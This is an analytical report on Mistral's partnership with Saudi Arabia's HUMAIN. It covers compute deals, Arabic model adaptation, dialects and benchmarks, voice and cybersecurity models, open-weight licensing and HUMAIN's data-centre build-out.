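If five companies each wanted 10 MW, to use invented figures, each order would be too small to justify its own site, but the combined 50 MW would exceed the capacity of Mistral's data centre near Paris. The buyers reserve a share of scarce computing capacity. They also take the risk that Mistral builds late, or that computing becomes cheaper while they are still paying the old price.

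Five anchor customers have signed: ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Their commitments are firmer than anything in the HUMAIN announcement, but they are weaker evidence of open demand than they appear, because ASML partly owns Mistral, having led its 2025 funding round, and Caisse des Dépôts belongs to a state that wants Mistral to succeed. Mistral has not disclosed how much capacity the five bought, at what price, or when it will be delivered.

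The scheme also seems to conflict with the case against dependence. In September Mistral promised that customers would never be "locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". A buyer of compute units commits to one vendor for five years, and most of the machines have not been built yet, though the buyer can run other developers' open models on them.

In Saudi Arabia, Mistral could be the customer instead. If it booked space in a HUMAIN data centre, its commitment would help HUMAIN to build.

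### Microsoft

Mistral's largest known computing deal is with Microsoft, an American company. Their relationship dates from 2024, when Mistral needed computing capacity and Microsoft announced a multi-year partnership that gave it access to the Azure cloud for developing and selling models. ITPro's *Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned* reported within days that European regulators were looking at the partnership.

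On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral announced an agreement under which Microsoft will spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing capacity in Europe, equipped with thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. Microsoft already held shares in Mistral and took no new stake. The companies gave no exact sum or number of megawatts, and Mensch declined to discuss the details with Dastin. Still, Microsoft has committed to far more in this agreement than Mistral has in Riyadh, where it promised to "explore".

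Microsoft's customers will be able to develop software using Mistral's data centres in France. Microsoft also added two Mistral models, Medium 3.5 and OCR 4, to Foundry, its service for building AI applications.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described the aim as combining American and European technology with "continuous and assured access". This seems at odds with freeing Europe from American suppliers, since Microsoft's money pays for American chips and Microsoft then sells access to them. But it fits the definition of sovereignty as customer control, because a customer may choose an American cloud and remain free to leave.

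Under their agreement, Microsoft and Mistral plan to pursue business customers together "across Europe and globally", with regulated industries among the main targets. Nothing in the published terms of either deal gives HUMAIN sole rights in Saudi Arabia. A Saudi bank might eventually be able to buy the same Mistral model from HUMAIN, Microsoft or Mistral itself, so HUMAIN would need to offer something the others do not.

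### Abu Dhabi and Morocco

HUMAIN is at least the third partner Mistral has announced in the Arab world. In May 2025, Mistral agreed with Abu Dhabi's G42 to develop models and infrastructure together for Europe, the Middle East and developing countries elsewhere. In September 2025, it agreed with Morocco's government to help build up a national AI sector. Middle East AI News describes both agreements as part of a wider push into the region.

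By early December 2026, nineteen months after the G42 signing and fifteen after the Moroccan one, no joint model, data centre, named customer or contract value from either agreement had become public. This does not prove that the projects failed, because work for governments can go unpublicised for a long time. But the two agreements use similar language to the third and so offer a rough base rate, which makes it reasonable to expect no visible results from the third until there is evidence otherwise.

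Mistral's closest thing to a result in Abu Dhabi came through MGX, an Emirati investment fund, rather than G42. Mistral, MGX, Bpifrance and Nvidia have discussed a 1.4 GW campus near Paris that might open in 2028. If the partners build it, Gulf money will have paid for part of Europe's independence in AI. The plan resembles the 1 GW campus in the French-Emirati framework and probably owes more to the two governments than to the G42 partnership.

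### A European champion in the Gulf

Mistral was marketing its products beyond Europe more than a year before the HUMAIN deal. When it introduced its cloud, it addressed countries in Europe, the Middle East, Asia and the southern hemisphere that wanted an "alternative to US or China-based cloud and AI providers". In August 2026 it wrote that "every enterprise and country must be in control of the models it uses" and called Europe the place where its framework begins. Singapore's home-affairs technology agency is already a customer. If Mistral's product is control for whoever buys it, refusing to sell to a Saudi bank, or to any other customer outside Europe, would be hard to justify.

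Many of Mistral's supporters back it because they want Europe to be more independent. Olivier Sichel, who runs Caisse des Dépôts, said when endorsing the compute units that "Innovating without relying on foreign actors is an imperative for Europe". The Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the September round, exists for a similar reason. These supporters can reasonably ask why scarce engineers should work on Arabic models for a company that the Saudi state controls. They can also ask what happens to Mistral's independence if a single foreign government becomes one of its largest customers. Hundreds of millions of euros is a lot for a company of its size, even spread over several years.

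Defenders of the deal argue that a European developer that sells only in Europe will probably stay too small to catch up with its American competitors, and that Saudi revenue could pay for Mistral's research in Paris. The deal strengthens Mistral at home if HUMAIN pays for models, but if Mistral spends its own funds on Saudi data centres, European investors will be paying for capacity outside Europe.

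The strain is slight for now, because Mistral has booked nothing in the kingdom and says it might use HUMAIN's sites to meet "local compute needs", which suggests running models for customers in the region. Training its next flagship model in Saudi Arabia would increase the strain, because Mistral promotes Large 4 partly as a model trained in Europe.

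## Adapting models to Arabic, voice and cybersecurity

Mistral and HUMAIN announced two kinds of work on models: localizing existing ones and training new frontier models. Localization costs far less because it starts with weights that have already been trained, while a new frontier model must be trained from scratch.

Much of the public information about adapting a model to Arabic comes from the Saudi side. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, started the ALLaM project before HUMAIN existed. It began by turning Llama 2, an American model trained mainly on English, into a bilingual Arabic-English model. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps.

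### Splitting Arabic into tokens

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary by running software on a large sample of writing. The software starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that most often occurs side by side, until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while most Arabic words remain split into pieces.

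When the Riyadh bank's assistant tells a customer about a replacement card, it can say "and we will send it" in one Arabic word, وسنرسلها (*wasanursiluha*), because the equivalents of "and", "will", "we" and "it" all attach to the verb. The word has eight letters, since written Arabic usually omits short vowels.

| Text | How the tokenizer cuts it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "and we will send it" | One token per word | 5 |
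| *wasanursiluha*, with good Arabic vocabulary | *wasa* + *nursilu* + *ha* | 3 |
| *wasanursiluha*, letter by letter | Eight letters | 8 |
| *wasanursiluha*, byte by byte | Two bytes for each letter | 16 |

These splits are illustrative, but Bari and colleagues report that tokenizers like Llama 2's often break Arabic words into single characters, or even into bytes, the smaller units computers use to store characters.

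A better vocabulary can reduce the number of tokens a model needs for Arabic text. HUMAIN's *POWERING THE NEXT GENERATION OF AI* lists more than 500 billion Arabic tokens and more than 380 billion Arabic words of training text for the current ALLaM, or about 1.3 tokens per word. If an average Arabic word has five letters, a 100-word answer takes about 130 tokens at that rate and 500 if each letter is a separate token. Splitting words into letters would therefore require nearly four times as many steps to produce the answer, one for each token. A service that charges by the token would also charge nearly four times as much, and the model could take in only about a quarter as much Arabic text at once.

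Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the penalty is probably much smaller for Mistral Large 4, which was trained on multilingual text. HUMAIN could easily check this by running the same Arabic documents through both companies' tokenizers.

To address this, SDAIA built a second tokenizer from Arabic text and added its tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary. Llama 2 had no weights for the new tokens, so the team started a token like *nursilu* with the average of the weights Llama 2 already had for its smaller pieces. The model then learned Arabic much faster than it did when the new tokens started with random weights.

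### Further training on Arabic text

The next step is to continue training the model to predict the next token, now on text with a large share of Arabic. SDAIA trained its 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter (weight) versions of Llama 2 on another 1.2 trillion tokens, and the 70-billion version on another 600 billion. About 45% of the text was Arabic and 55% English. The team included English because a model trained only on a new language tends to lose what it knew in the old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They chose the proportions after testing six mixes in short runs.

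Good Arabic text is scarce. After removing duplicates, spam and very short pages, SDAIA had 270 billion tokens of Arabic text written by people. It doubled that by machine-translating English encyclopedia articles, books, web pages and scientific papers. Bari and colleagues found that the translations made training steadier and helped the model keep its English. They are less useful for teaching it about Saudi Arabia, because translating an article about American mortgages doesn't add any information about Saudi Arabia.

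The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, first on 4 trillion tokens of English and then on the same bilingual mix, because small trials had suggested that starting with both languages could slow the learning of each. As a result, most of the model's training text was in English. Only about 10% was in Arabic, and only about 5% was originally written in Arabic.

The from-scratch model did better than the adapted one of the same size, but it needed 5.2 trillion tokens of training, compared with 1.2 trillion for the adapted model. Adaptation therefore took SDAIA less than a quarter as much computing, because Meta had already trained Llama 2. The same saving, on a larger scale, is a good reason for HUMAIN to start from a partner's weights.

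### Tuning on instructions and preferences

At this point the model can continue Arabic text, but it is not yet a good assistant. If a customer asks why a withdrawal in Dubai cost extra, it might write three more similar questions instead of answering. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on example requests paired with suitable answers.

Preference training then teaches the model to favor better answers. A reviewer compares two replies to the Dubai question, one that lists the whole fee schedule in stiff formal Arabic and one that gives the fee and why it applied. The reviewer picks the second, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. HUMAIN (2025) reports that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine ALLaM 34B, the 34-billion-parameter model behind its chat service.

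Tuning needs far less text than the trillion or so tokens of further training, and a bank could afford it. It works best for teaching a model how to behave. A model that has never learned the vocabulary of Saudi lending will probably still make mistakes with it after being tuned on a few thousand examples of polite answers.

### What counts as a new frontier model

HUMAIN uses "frontier" so loosely that it blurs the distinction between localizing an existing model and training a new one. On 3 September, ten days after the Mistral announcement, it released humain-m3, which it calls a frontier Arabic-language model. Dou reports in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* that HUMAIN commissioned it from MiniMax, a developer in Shanghai. The model has 428 billion parameters and is based on MiniMax's M3, with further training on more than a trillion tokens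 of native Arabic. That is roughly four times as many native Arabic tokens as SDAIA had, although counts vary by tokenizer.

humain-m3 is a very large localized model, as defined above. By HUMAIN's usage, Mistral could fulfil the plan for "frontier models that perform strongly in Arabic" by localizing Large 4 in the same way, rather than training a new model from scratch.

According to Alhamawi (2026), in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, HUMAIN's chief executive presented plans on 11 November that include an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters, about three times as many as Large 4. The model "will be available in Saudi Arabia in December", which could mean either that HUMAIN trained it or that HUMAIN will run another developer's model on its machines.

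### Dialects

Newspapers, laws and most books use Modern Standard Arabic, which people across the region learn at school and rarely speak at home. In everyday speech they use dialects that differ in grammar and common words. "Now" is *al-an* in the standard language, *al-hin* in Riyadh, *dahin* in Jeddah and *dilwa'ti* in Cairo. A customer messaging a bank will probably use dialect, so an assistant trained mostly on books and news is at a disadvantage. SDAIA's Arabic text came from web pages, news, books, Wikipedia, and transcripts of spoken books and news. Apart from some of the web pages, nearly all of it would be in the standard language.

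The usual remedy is to collect more dialect, as in the project that Arab News' *Saudi dataset cuts AI errors in Arabic dialects* (2026) covered in October. The improvement is hard to measure because different scoring methods can give different results. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) scored models' output for each country by counting short runs of words that matched a reference text, using software to estimate how close the two texts were in meaning, and asking another language model for a mark out of five. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best proprietary model in the comparison, scored less than half as high on matching words for Tunisian Arabic as for Saudi (0.16 against 0.34). The gap in meaning scores was much smaller (0.84 against 0.90), and the language model's marks were almost the same (4.50 and 4.51).

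Neither word matching nor automated marking is fully reliable. Dialects have no fixed spelling, so a good Tunisian sentence may match the reference poorly. Automated marking may also miss bad Tunisian, and *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. In that study, human experts and five frontier models graded the same 302 answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. The models were least reliable as graders on questions that required a native speaker's unstated cultural knowledge. A bank that wants its assistant to sound right in Jeddah should probably hire people from Jeddah to evaluate it.

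### The standard tests and their results

Most published Arabic scores come from a few tests. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) describes them as follows.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | Knowledge and reasoning, with questions from school curricula in the region |
| EXAMS | High-school subjects |
| Translated MMLU | General knowledge, with questions translated from English |
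| MadinahQA | Arabic sentence structure and word forms |
| AlGhafa | Reading comprehension, recognizing sentiment and related skills |
| AraTrust | Safety, including risks specific to Arab culture |
| ALRAGE | Answering from Arabic documents supplied with the question |

Only the last of these closely resembles a bank assistant's work, and none tests whether a model can hold a conversation in Najdi, the dialect of Riyadh.

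Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) compared leading models on tests of this kind in December 2025. LLM-X, from the Emirati company Arabic.AI, had the highest average score and led on six tests. The best open-weight model was Qwen3 235B, a general-purpose Chinese model, with an average of 78.6%, and three other general-purpose open-weight models were in the top ten. Stanford turned off extended reasoning and left out models that cannot work without it, so the ranking excludes some systems that a customer might well choose.

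HUMAIN reported a higher average for humain-m3, 89.37% on seven public Arabic tests, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This average is comparable with Stanford's only if the tests and settings were the same. HUMAIN also chose the tests, and a trillion tokens of Arabic web text may well contain some of the questions.

HUMAIN cites a check of ALLaM 34B by Cohere, a Canadian developer that has also agreed to build Arabic models with HUMAIN. ALLaM was the most advanced Arabic model "built in the Arab world" by Cohere's measurements on MMLU, but that category excludes every model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the Chinese developers. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* reports strong results in dialect, reasoning, safety and switching between languages. The evaluation was run through HUMAIN Chat, a closed web service, so the model's own contribution is hard to separate from the rest of the product.

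Stanford CRFM's newer test, *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (2026), is closer to what regulated industries need. It includes legal questions that each model answers twice, with and without the relevant statute. The difference between the two scores indicates how much a model depends on being given the text. A bank would normally supply the text, so the score with the statute matters more to it. The test covers some of Mistral's Large models, but Stanford published it in late May, a little over four months before the preview of Large 4.

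### Whether specialised Arabic models still win

Mistral released an earlier specialised model, Saba, in February 2025. It has 24 billion parameters and was trained on carefully selected text from the Middle East and South Asia. Mistral (2025) described it as more accurate than models over five times its size and light enough to run on a single processor at the customer's premises. The newsletter Data Phoenix reported that Saba beat Mistral's general model of about the same size on Arabic tests, as well as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini.

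Mistral retired Saba on 30 September 2025, seven and a half months after releasing it, and now directs its users to Small 4, a general model. This is fairly good evidence that training on regional text gives a specialised model a real advantage over general models of the same size and date, but that the advantage fades when the next general model comes out with better reasoning and more Arabic than the last.

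General models are still weaker in Arabic, though. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) tested models on the same medical questions in Arabic and English and found that nearly all the models were less accurate in Arabic. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 did about equally well in both. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps, and medical training did not eliminate the gap.

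So specialisation still seems worthwhile, provided the developer starts from a strong general model and repeats the work whenever a better one appears. The reported success of humain-m3 is consistent with this. A small model trained separately for Arabic seems less suitable for difficult work, though it may remain the cheapest way to answer simple questions.

SDAIA released early versions of ALLaM through Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2024 and the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025. HUMAIN took over the project after the company launched in May 2025 and trained the 34-billion-parameter version from scratch, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. ALLaM 34B is small by current standards, but it has strengths that a Saudi buyer may value, including a Saudi owner and a large collection of Arabic books (more than 394,000, by HUMAIN's count). HUMAIN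 probably wants partners' models beside ALLaM because catching up with general models on programming or long office tasks would take far more training, and it can get those abilities from other developers' models. It already does so to some extent, since Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* mentions Nvidia's open Nemotron models in the training of HUMAIN Chat.

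HUMAIN also does not want to depend on one supplier. Its developer platform, HUMAIN Node, lets customers swap models without changing the underlying computing and security arrangements, according to Middle East AI News (2026). A customer could send card questions to ALLaM and a difficult contract to a larger model, then replace either model a year later.

Mistral faces competition from HUMAIN's other partners. Between 24 August and 3 September, HUMAIN announced the Mistral deal, an investment of undisclosed size in Arabic.AI, and the model from MiniMax. Wamda's *Arabic.AI secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026) lists the first uses of the Arabic.AI partnership as translation, digitising archives and processing documents such as contracts and compliance filings. Regulated industries buy these services, and Mistral also sells a document reader. An Arabic version of Large 4 would have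 to outperform humain-m3 or appeal to buyers who would rather not use a Chinese model.

### Voice

A telephone assistant usually combines three models. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech generator converts the reply to speech. Speech recognition errors carry through to the later stages, so if the recogniser gets a card number wrong, even a very good language model will look up the wrong card.

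Developers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the speaker said. Suppose a caller from Jeddah says, "*Abgha aghayyir al-PIN hagg al-bitaga dahin*" ("I want to change the card's PIN now"). If the system writes *bin* for "PIN" and misses *dahin*, it has made two errors in six words, a rate of 33%. The two errors count equally, even though losing "PIN" makes the request meaningless and losing "now" does little harm.

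"PIN" is an example of code-switching, the mixing of languages within a conversation or sentence. Saudi office workers do it constantly with technical and banking terms. It is difficult for a recogniser because speakers give the English word an Arabic article and accent, and Arabic has no *p*. Dialect also complicates measurement. If the system recognises *dahin* correctly but spells it differently from the reference transcript, the scoring software may count an error.

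Even low error rates can be too high for a bank. With a 5% error rate and independent errors, a system would get all sixteen digits of a card number right only 44% of the time. Digits are easier to recognise than most words, so real systems should do better, but a bank would still want the assistant to read the number back.

Mistral has a full set of current speech products. It listed Arabic among the 13 languages supported by its February 2026 transcription models and reported error rates on FLEURS, a collection of recordings of people reading sentences aloud. Read speech is much easier to transcribe than a hurried call in Hijazi, the dialect of Jeddah. Users could also give the models a list of expected words, such as a bank's product names, but Mistral had optimised this feature for English.

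On 20 October Mistral replaced them with the Voxtral 3 family, which its *Changelog* (2026) lists as three transcription models and a speech generator, all in preview. The generator can imitate a voice from a sample without extra training. A bank could use it to give its assistant a Saudi voice cheaply, but fraudsters could also use it to impersonate customers at banks that still identify them by voice. On the same day Mistral released Voice Agents, a service that links speech recognition, a language model and a speech generator for use by telephone or in a browser.

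HUMAIN has built similar voice technology. HUMAIN Chat accepted speech in several Arabic dialects when it launched in August 2025. In November 2026 the company introduced Humain Voice, which combines speech recognition, speech generation and voice agents. It handles Najdi, Hijazi, Gulf and other dialects, and switching between Arabic and English, according to Telecompaper's *Humain Voice debuts as Arabic-first speech AI*. HUMAIN presented it as its own product, with no public link to Mistral.

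Voice was one of the two areas where the companies planned to start, and three months later each sells its own complete voice system. They could still combine the two, for example by training Voxtral on HUMAIN's dialect recordings, but they would face competition even then. In July, Cohere (2026) released a free Arabic speech recogniser trained on dialects, professional vocabulary and code-switching, and reported that it had the lowest average error rate of any open-source model on Hugging Face's Arabic ranking. Cohere built it by training a general multilingual recogniser extensively on Arabic, the same approach that worked for humain-m3.

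### Cybersecurity

The companies do not explain what they mean by cybersecurity models. The usual defensive uses are searching software for flaws, proposing repairs, and sorting the thousands of alerts that a large company's systems produce each day.

Suppose the bank's app lets a customer view a statement by sending the server an account number. If the programmers forgot to check that the number belongs to that customer, anyone logged in could read other people's statements. A model that is good at analyzing code can detect the missing check and suggest adding it, but a thief could use the same model to find the flaw and steal statements.

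Defenders have some advantages, since they have the source code, can test openly, and can repair a flaw for everyone at once. But attackers need only one flaw that nobody has fixed yet. The French AI and Digital Council's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this as an old contest in which progress on one side always prompts a response from the other. That seems right over several years, but a bank that receives the new tools six months after attackers do could be exposed in the meantime.

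European banks had that worry in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws. Mistral was developing an alternative and had discussed it with European banks, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Mistral already helped some banking customers look for flaws and wanted a standard product to sell more widely. Its changelog had listed no such model by 22 October. A week before the HUMAIN announcement, Mistral advertised for a cybersecurity software engineer in *Software Engineer, CyberSecurity* (2026), but the job title alone doesn't show whether the engineer would build a product or protect Mistral's own systems.

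Saudi banks could have the same reasons to buy. Cybersecurity models need little adaptation to Arabic because programming languages are the same everywhere, although fraudulent emails and incident reports do come in Arabic. Being able to run the model locally matters more, since a tool that searches for flaws has to read a bank's source code and security logs, which the bank would be unwise to send to anyone else.

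Cybersecurity is also where open weights are hardest to justify. If Mistral published a model that was very good at finding security flaws, it could not withdraw it, and users could train away its refusals to help attackers. Sharing the weights only with HUMAIN would avoid wide release, but Mistral would have to trust a state-controlled company, and the state might use the model's ability to find flaws for surveillance. Mistral could instead keep the weights and sell access to the model, but then Saudi customers would depend on an outside platform, which the collaboration is supposed to avoid.

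### "Adapted and owned on open weights"

In the August announcement, Mistral and HUMAIN promise that models can be "adapted and owned on open weights". Having a copy of a model's weights, having permission to use them and owning them are different things, and Mistral's licences vary considerably between models.

| Mistral model | Licence | A large bank runs it for itself | HUMAIN sells access to it |
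|---|---|---|---|
| Large 3 (December 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Free | Free |
| Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | Modified MIT, with a revenue limit | Needs separate terms | Probably needs separate terms |
| Large 4 (October 2026) | Free until the user sells hosting | Free | Probably needs separate terms |

Red Hot Cyber's *Mistral AI Unveils Powerful Open Source Models for Advanced AI Applications* (2025) reports that the whole Mistral 3 range is licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the software if they keep the legal notices. Less than a year later, Mistral replaced Large 3 with Large 4, which has stricter terms. HUMAIN therefore cannot assume it can resell Mistral's next model on the same terms as the last one, unless a contract guarantees it.

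If the bank tunes Large 4 on its own conversations, the result may be a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of adjustments that works only with the original weights. Either way, the result depends on Mistral's weights, so the bank owns it only subject to Mistral's licence. The bank can keep the file private and run it for years, but it would probably need Mistral's agreement to sell a hosted banking assistant to smaller Saudi banks, even if it did all the tuning itself.

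A contract can give a customer more or fewer rights than the public licence does. Mistral says that a model it trains on a client's private material stays "exclusive and private" to that client. That keeps competitors from using the model, but it does not establish whether the client may take the weights to another supplier for retraining. The contract's wording is especially important because many countries have not settled whether copyright covers model weights.

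HUMAIN's arrangement with MiniMax suggests how such a contract might work. HUMAIN commissioned and paid for humain-m3, which carries its name, but it plans to publish the weights under the MiniMax Community License, so the Chinese developer's terms apparently still apply. If Mistral builds an Arabic model for HUMAIN from Large 4, Mistral's terms could easily apply to that model too. HUMAIN would have a stronger claim to a model trained from scratch at its own expense, but that would cost much more.

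### The learning loop

An assistant's weights stay fixed while it answers questions, so it improves only when somebody collects records of its use, picks out the failures, writes better answers and trains the model again. At the bank, the records might show that the assistant keeps misunderstanding *dahin*, and a few hundred corrected conversations could fix that in the next version. Whoever stores the records and trains the model controls how the assistant improves.

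When HUMAIN launched HUMAIN Chat, it claimed that all large language models become more capable the more people use them, and the product's web page tells users, "The more you use it, the better it gets." Use alone does not improve a model, but HUMAIN can improve the service by keeping users' conversations or feedback and training on them. Users then supply the data while HUMAIN controls the process, as is common with free consumer apps. HUMAIN and Mistral promise the opposite to business customers, who are supposed to control the process themselves.

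A bank can have that control if it runs and trains its own model, but it needs engineers, evaluators who speak the right dialects, and spare computing capacity for each round of training. Many banks will prefer to pay HUMAIN or Mistral to do the work. The contract then has to specify who may keep the conversations, whether the conversations may be used to improve models for other customers, and who gets the new weights.

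Both suppliers would have good reason to want the conversations. Speech models lack training data from real telephone calls in Saudi dialects, and a large bank records thousands of these calls a day. If every customer keeps its recordings to itself, neither Mistral nor HUMAIN can use them to improve its models for the next customer. The bank could offer some of its recordings, with names and numbers removed, in exchange for a lower price. That might be a sensible trade, but the bank would give up part of the control that the two companies advertise.

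## HUMAIN's data centres and what Mistral could use

HUMAIN has probably built a small fraction of its target capacity so far, which limits how much Mistral could use and how soon.

HUMAIN's figures for its projects range from 14 MW to 6 GW and mix four kinds of capacity: announced (planned), contracted (a builder has signed to deliver it), under construction, and running (the chips are powered and in use). A Mistral customer in Riyadh could use only running capacity today.

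### The sites

HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Bloomberg in August 2025 that work had started on the company's first data centres, in Riyadh and Dammam. Each was planned to have up to 100 MW at first, and both were due to open in early 2026. It is unclear how much of that capacity is now running.

The project with Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS) is easier to follow because this Saudi contractor is publicly listed and must disclose large contracts. *MIS signs SAR 1.88 bn deal with HUMAIN* (Ismail, 2026) reports that MIS signed a contract on 4 March 2026 for a first data centre, which was to have 50 MW and take 12 months. On 25 August, the day after the Mistral announcement, HUMAIN raised the project to 250 MW, as the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *"إم آي إس" ترفع عقد "هيوماين" فوق 8.8 مليار* (2026). MIS and HUMAIN signed the larger agreement in September.

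MIS is building the 250 MW it signed for in stages, under numbered work orders. The first order covers the original 50 MW. According to Akhbaar 24's *"إم آي إس" تستلم أمر العمل الأول من "هيوماين" بقدرة 50 ميغاواط*, MIS has recorded income from that order since the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that building is under way. Orders 3 and 4 arrived on 10 October, and Al-Eqtisadiah reports that MIS has 16 months to complete each.

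HUMAIN and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun building 100 MW of data centre capacity at Oxagon, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Oxagon is an industrial city on the Red Sea coast, part of the NEOM development. The 100 MW is part of the 360 MW first phase of a campus that DataVolt wants to expand to 1.5 GW. Gad (2026), in *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of 360MW AI Data Center in NEOM*, gives 2028 as the opening date. Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, may take up to 50 MW of the 100 MW under what Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* calls a preliminary framework agreement.

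The October plan with Nvidia is about chips more than buildings. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), citing The National, reports 14 MW of Nvidia's B300 chips (about 6,000) and 70 MW of the newer Vera Rubin chips (about 21,000). The unnamed American customer gets 50 MW of the Vera Rubin capacity, and HUMAIN's own cloud business gets the other 20 MW. Both projects still depend on final agreements.

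HUMAIN is also looking for a builder for a site in Riyadh called Al-Saad, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

| Project | Capacity | Latest dated step | Kind | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sites, Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 MW each | Building reported, August 2025 | Under construction, perhaps partly running | Early 2026 |
| MIS, first data centre | 50 MW | Work order reported, October 2026 | Under construction | About spring 2027 |
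| MIS, expansion | 200 MW | Agreement signed September 2026, orders 3 and 4 in October | Contracted | From early 2028 |
| Oxagon, with DataVolt | 100 MW | Building reported, September 2026 | Under construction | 2028 |
| Nvidia B300 chips | 14 MW | Plan, October 2026 | Announced | From late 2026 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, US customer | 50 MW | Plan, October 2026 | Announced | June 2027 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, HUMAIN's cloud | 20 MW | Plan, October 2026 | Announced | July or August 2027 |
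| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 | Tender, October 2026 | Announced | Not given |

The MIS sites will open on the dates given only if the contractor finishes on time. Adding up the whole capacity column could count some capacity twice, because HUMAIN may well house the Nvidia chips at one of the other sites. HUMAIN also did not say in its October post whether the 84 MW counts towards its earlier targets.

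The largest plans are the least firm. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that HUMAIN has chosen a contractor for a 6 GW campus under "early contractor involvement", which usually means the builder helps with the design before the full price is agreed. According to Arab News' *Saudi PIF-backed Humain awards AI data center project to MIS* (2025), HUMAIN and the Saudi telecoms company stc plan a joint venture of up to 1 GW, which would start at 250 MW and grow only if customers want more.

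The evidence that HUMAIN has computing capacity in operation is indirect. Its chat service must run on some working machines, and it rents space for machines in other companies' buildings. Argaam's *MIS wins SAR 51.2M project with HUMAIN* (2025) reports that HUMAIN awarded MIS a contract worth 51 million riyals in October 2025 to house clusters of AI chips. Al-Eqtisadiah's *"المعمر" توسع مشاريعها مع "هيوماين" بترسية تشكل 30% من إيراداتها* (2026) reports a second hosting award, worth more than 381 million riyals, in June 2026. HUMAIN would have little reason to rent on that scale if it had plenty of finished data centres. Aramco may have added some working machines in November, since its AI assets had included a data centre with 19,000 Groq chips.

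### Two targets for 2030

*Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reported in September that HUMAIN aimed for 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity across Saudi Arabia by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Two months later, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026) gave the 2030 target as 3 GW of data centre capacity.

Part of the gap could arise because the smaller figure counts only the power for computers, while the larger one also includes cooling and other equipment. Infra, the state infrastructure fund that lends to HUMAIN, wants the sites it finances to draw no more than 1.4 times the power that reaches the computers, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At that ratio, 1.9 GW of computers would need a supply of about 2.7 GW, which is close to 3 GW. HUMAIN might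 also be counting sites abroad in the larger figure, since its 2025 plan with Nvidia covered the United States as well as Saudi Arabia. It may instead have raised its target.

Both targets are far above the kingdom's existing capacity. According to official figures, all data centres in the kingdom had a combined capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 440 MW in 2025 (MCIT, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026) and 68 MW in 2021. HUMAIN alone would need four times the national total to reach the lower target of 1.9 GW, and more than six times to reach the higher target of 3 GW. If it starts from close to zero and has four years left, it would have to add about 475 MW a year for the lower target or 750 MW a year for the higher one, while the whole country has been adding roughly 90 MW a year.

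The MIS project, the first 100 MW at Oxagon and the first two sites come to at most 550 MW. That is a lot to build for a company founded in 2025, but it is less than a third of the lower target of 1.9 GW. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal expects installed capacity in the whole kingdom to reach only 1 GW by 2030, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*. If HUMAIN finishes its 550 MW and none of it is already in the official count, those projects alone would bring the kingdom to 1 GW. Other companies are building too, so the forecast looks somewhat cautious. But even if the kingdom reached twice the forecast capacity, HUMAIN would probably miss its 1.9 GW target.

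HUMAIN holds more than 200 plots, according to Nexithon Technologies, so it is unlikely to run short of land. Each plot still needs a grid connection, chips (which require American export licences) and customers.

### Training and inference need different sites

Training a large model requires thousands of chips in one place. After each batch of text, the chips must combine their adjustments to the weights before any of them can continue, so one slow link delays them all. The site needs a large block of power, very fast internal cabling, and enough cooling for every chip to run at full load for weeks. It can be far from users. If the power fails, the engineers restart from the last saved copy of the weights and lose some hours of work.

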